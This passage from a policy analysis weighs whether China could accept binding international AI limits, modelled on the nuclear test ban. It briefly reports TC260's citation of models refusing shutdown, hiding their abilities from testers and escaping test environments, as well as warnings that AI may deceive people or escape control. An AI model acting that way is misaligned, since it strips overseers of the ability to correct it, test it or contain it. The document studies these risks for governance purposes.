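In the 1990s the foreign ministry persuaded the leadership to accept the test ban. Several Chinese bodies now work on the dangers of advanced AI, though none is known to be pressing the leadership for a binding international limit. The leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025, include Zeng Yi, Xue Lan and Andrew Yao. A think tank under the industry ministry has added deception and loss of control to its safety tests, according to AI Safety in China. In a framework overseen by the internet regulator, TC260 calls for research into shared international norms on catastrophic risk, which is perhaps the closest thing to a request for limits in any official text.

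One of these bodies would need enough technical knowledge and authority to argue with the army and the companies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' approval "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through on decisions. The same problem applies in Washington, where senior officials change with each administration.

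Contacts between experts may help such advocates. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, says Chinese and American specialists have held unofficial talks for several years, on subjects from loss of control to the meaning of basic terms. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren write in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that they were in China two weeks before the May summit, making the American case about loss of control. American scientists made a similar visit to China's weapons laboratories in 1993. It is hard to show that either visit changed a decision, but Chinese officials can use an argument only if they have heard and understood it.

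Negotiators could easily give China a right to leave an AI treaty, but a country that left could exceed the treaty's limits quickly. The United States would need months to prepare a nuclear test, whereas a company with idle chips could probably start a large training run much sooner.

R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* cites the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as a warning. After Japan withdrew in 1934, the other countries had navies organised around limits that Japan no longer observed. Requiring long notice before withdrawal from an AI agreement, with monitors staying in place until the notice period ended, would reduce this risk while still allowing China to leave.

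### A fear that testing lacked

A government may fear what its own AI systems could do, which would give it a reason to comply with limits even where nobody could check. China did not fear its own nuclear tests, and would have had little reason to stop them if nobody else had cared.

Some Chinese officials have begun to describe that danger. TC260 cites industry reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, and broke out of test environments into real systems. It also says AI has begun to improve itself in a self-accelerating way, and calls for vigilance about whether people can foresee and control its direction. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found growing concern about loss of control in a Chinese plan for AI standards.

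Scientists have gone further. MIRI quotes Zeng telling the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and Yao warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". These warnings are probably sincere. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that most of the statements it collects are in Chinese, many from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, so they are unlikely to be meant to impress foreigners.

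The leaders' own beliefs are less clear. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute, a German centre for research on China, writes in the DigiChina forum that Xi's July speech was his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. She doubts that the speech reflects the same worry Western safety researchers have, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thinks Beijing has paid more attention to the safety of the underlying models as Chinese models have come closer to the most advanced ones. If she is right, Beijing's concern would grow as China caught up.

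Fear of losing control of AI does not by itself lead to a treaty, because most Chinese policymakers reportedly think they can govern AI with their own rules. They would want a treaty if they thought an American system could escape and harm China, or if competition with the United States stopped them from slowing down at home.

A serious incident might persuade China to accept binding limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a big enough threat can make even rivals cooperate quickly, though perhaps only if they can verify each other's compliance. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* quotes McGuire on a threat to both China and the United States, a biological weapon developed by a non-state actor using AI. He says such risks will eventually require cooperation, but he sees little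 willingness in China to make and keep robust commitments.

### Three possible limits

The first limit in the table would allow only humans to decide to launch nuclear weapons. The second would cap the computation used in any one training run. The third would ban AI that improves itself without human direction, for example by designing and training its successor with no human approving the steps.

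| Condition | Human control of nuclear launch | Cap on the largest training runs | Ban on undirected self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need met or replaceable | Yes, since leaders want to decide themselves | No | Partly, since companies could still use AI in research that people direct |
| Equal for rivals | Yes | Only if China can get the chips | Yes in form, though it would cost the leader more |
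| Rivals stop first | Both made the promise together in 2024 | No | No |
| Developing countries want it and China would be alone | Many probably do, but China already agrees | Unlikely | Possible, if they treat it as a matter of human control |
| Multilateral, light checking | No known method | Partly, through chips and power use | Hard, because it happens inside laboratories |
| An agency argues for it | The foreign ministry can defend an existing promise | None known | Scientists and the standards committee have raised the danger |
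| China can leave | Yes, and perhaps secretly | Yes, and quickly | Yes, and perhaps secretly |

Human control of nuclear launch comes closest to a binding AI limit that China could accept. China and the United States have already promised it, so a treaty would mostly turn an existing promise into a legal duty. Neither country would give up anything its leaders want or gain an advantage over the other.

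The missing condition is a way to check compliance. The two governments could describe their launch procedures to each other, but neither would let foreigners examine the software behind them. Without some form of checking, an agreement on AI in nuclear command would be a legal promise but not a fully binding limit. It would also not address the dangers of advanced AI outside nuclear command.

Of the two limits on developing AI, China might more readily accept the ban on undirected self-improvement. Scientists proposed it as one of their red lines at a 2024 meeting in Beijing attended by Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI, according to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024). The ban fits Xi's phrase about human control, so Chinese advocates could present it as China's own policy. China could also keep building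 more capable models, as long as people directed the work.

But that freedom also makes the ban hard to check because, as with the smallest nuclear tests, permitted and forbidden work would look much the same from outside. For example, a company could have an employee approve every change an AI system proposed without reading any of them. Negotiators would have to define what counts as human direction, perhaps by requiring a named person to approve each new training run after seeing the results of the last one.

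The cap is the easiest of the three to check but the hardest for China to accept, so negotiators might adopt its monitoring without the cap itself. If both countries declared their largest training runs, as Daley imagines, they could also declare who had ordered each one and what part AI had played in designing it. Monitors would miss self-improvement that needed little computation, but they might notice the largest cases.

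An agreement of this size is more plausible than a general slowdown, which *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) describes as unlikely. It would still require the United States to accept the same obligations.

### Does the precedent mislead?

The best argument against using the test ban as a guide is that China gave up a single military activity, nuclear testing, after getting most of what it needed from it. China lost no export industry, and other countries could detect any large violation. None of this is true of AI. NIPP calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap, when it is a general capability on which countries compete to build their industries. Policymakers who reason from 1996 might wait for China to finish developing AI, which has no end point, or give up chip controls in exchange for promises nobody can check.

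R Street adds that arms control has failed badly in other cases. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons immediately after signing the 1972 treaty banning them. Biology is arguably a closer match to AI than nuclear testing is, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons.

These are good objections to a cap on training runs, at least for now, but they are weaker against the rule on nuclear launch, which covers one use of AI in one kind of weapon. The biological weapons treaty had no inspection system, so the Soviet violation of it is a better argument for working on verification than for giving up on limits.

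Hatz replies more generally that the works in the review often use nuclear history to learn what would fail with AI, and that the differences between the two are useful for that purpose. In China's case, the differences explain why it would probably refuse a cap today, and why negotiators should look for limits on things it does not need. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* supports a treaty to do so but is similarly careful with precedents. The speaker says they show that governments have done somewhat similar things before, not that such a treaty would be normal or easy.

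The reply does not overcome the problem that AI development has no clear stopping point. China's need for nuclear tests had shrunk by the time it had to decide on the test ban in 1996, and nothing suggests that its need for better AI will shrink too. To accept any limit on AI development, China would have to fear losing control of AI or get something in return. So far the evidence of that fear is in speeches, standards and scientists' warnings, and the fear has not yet led China to give up a system it wanted.
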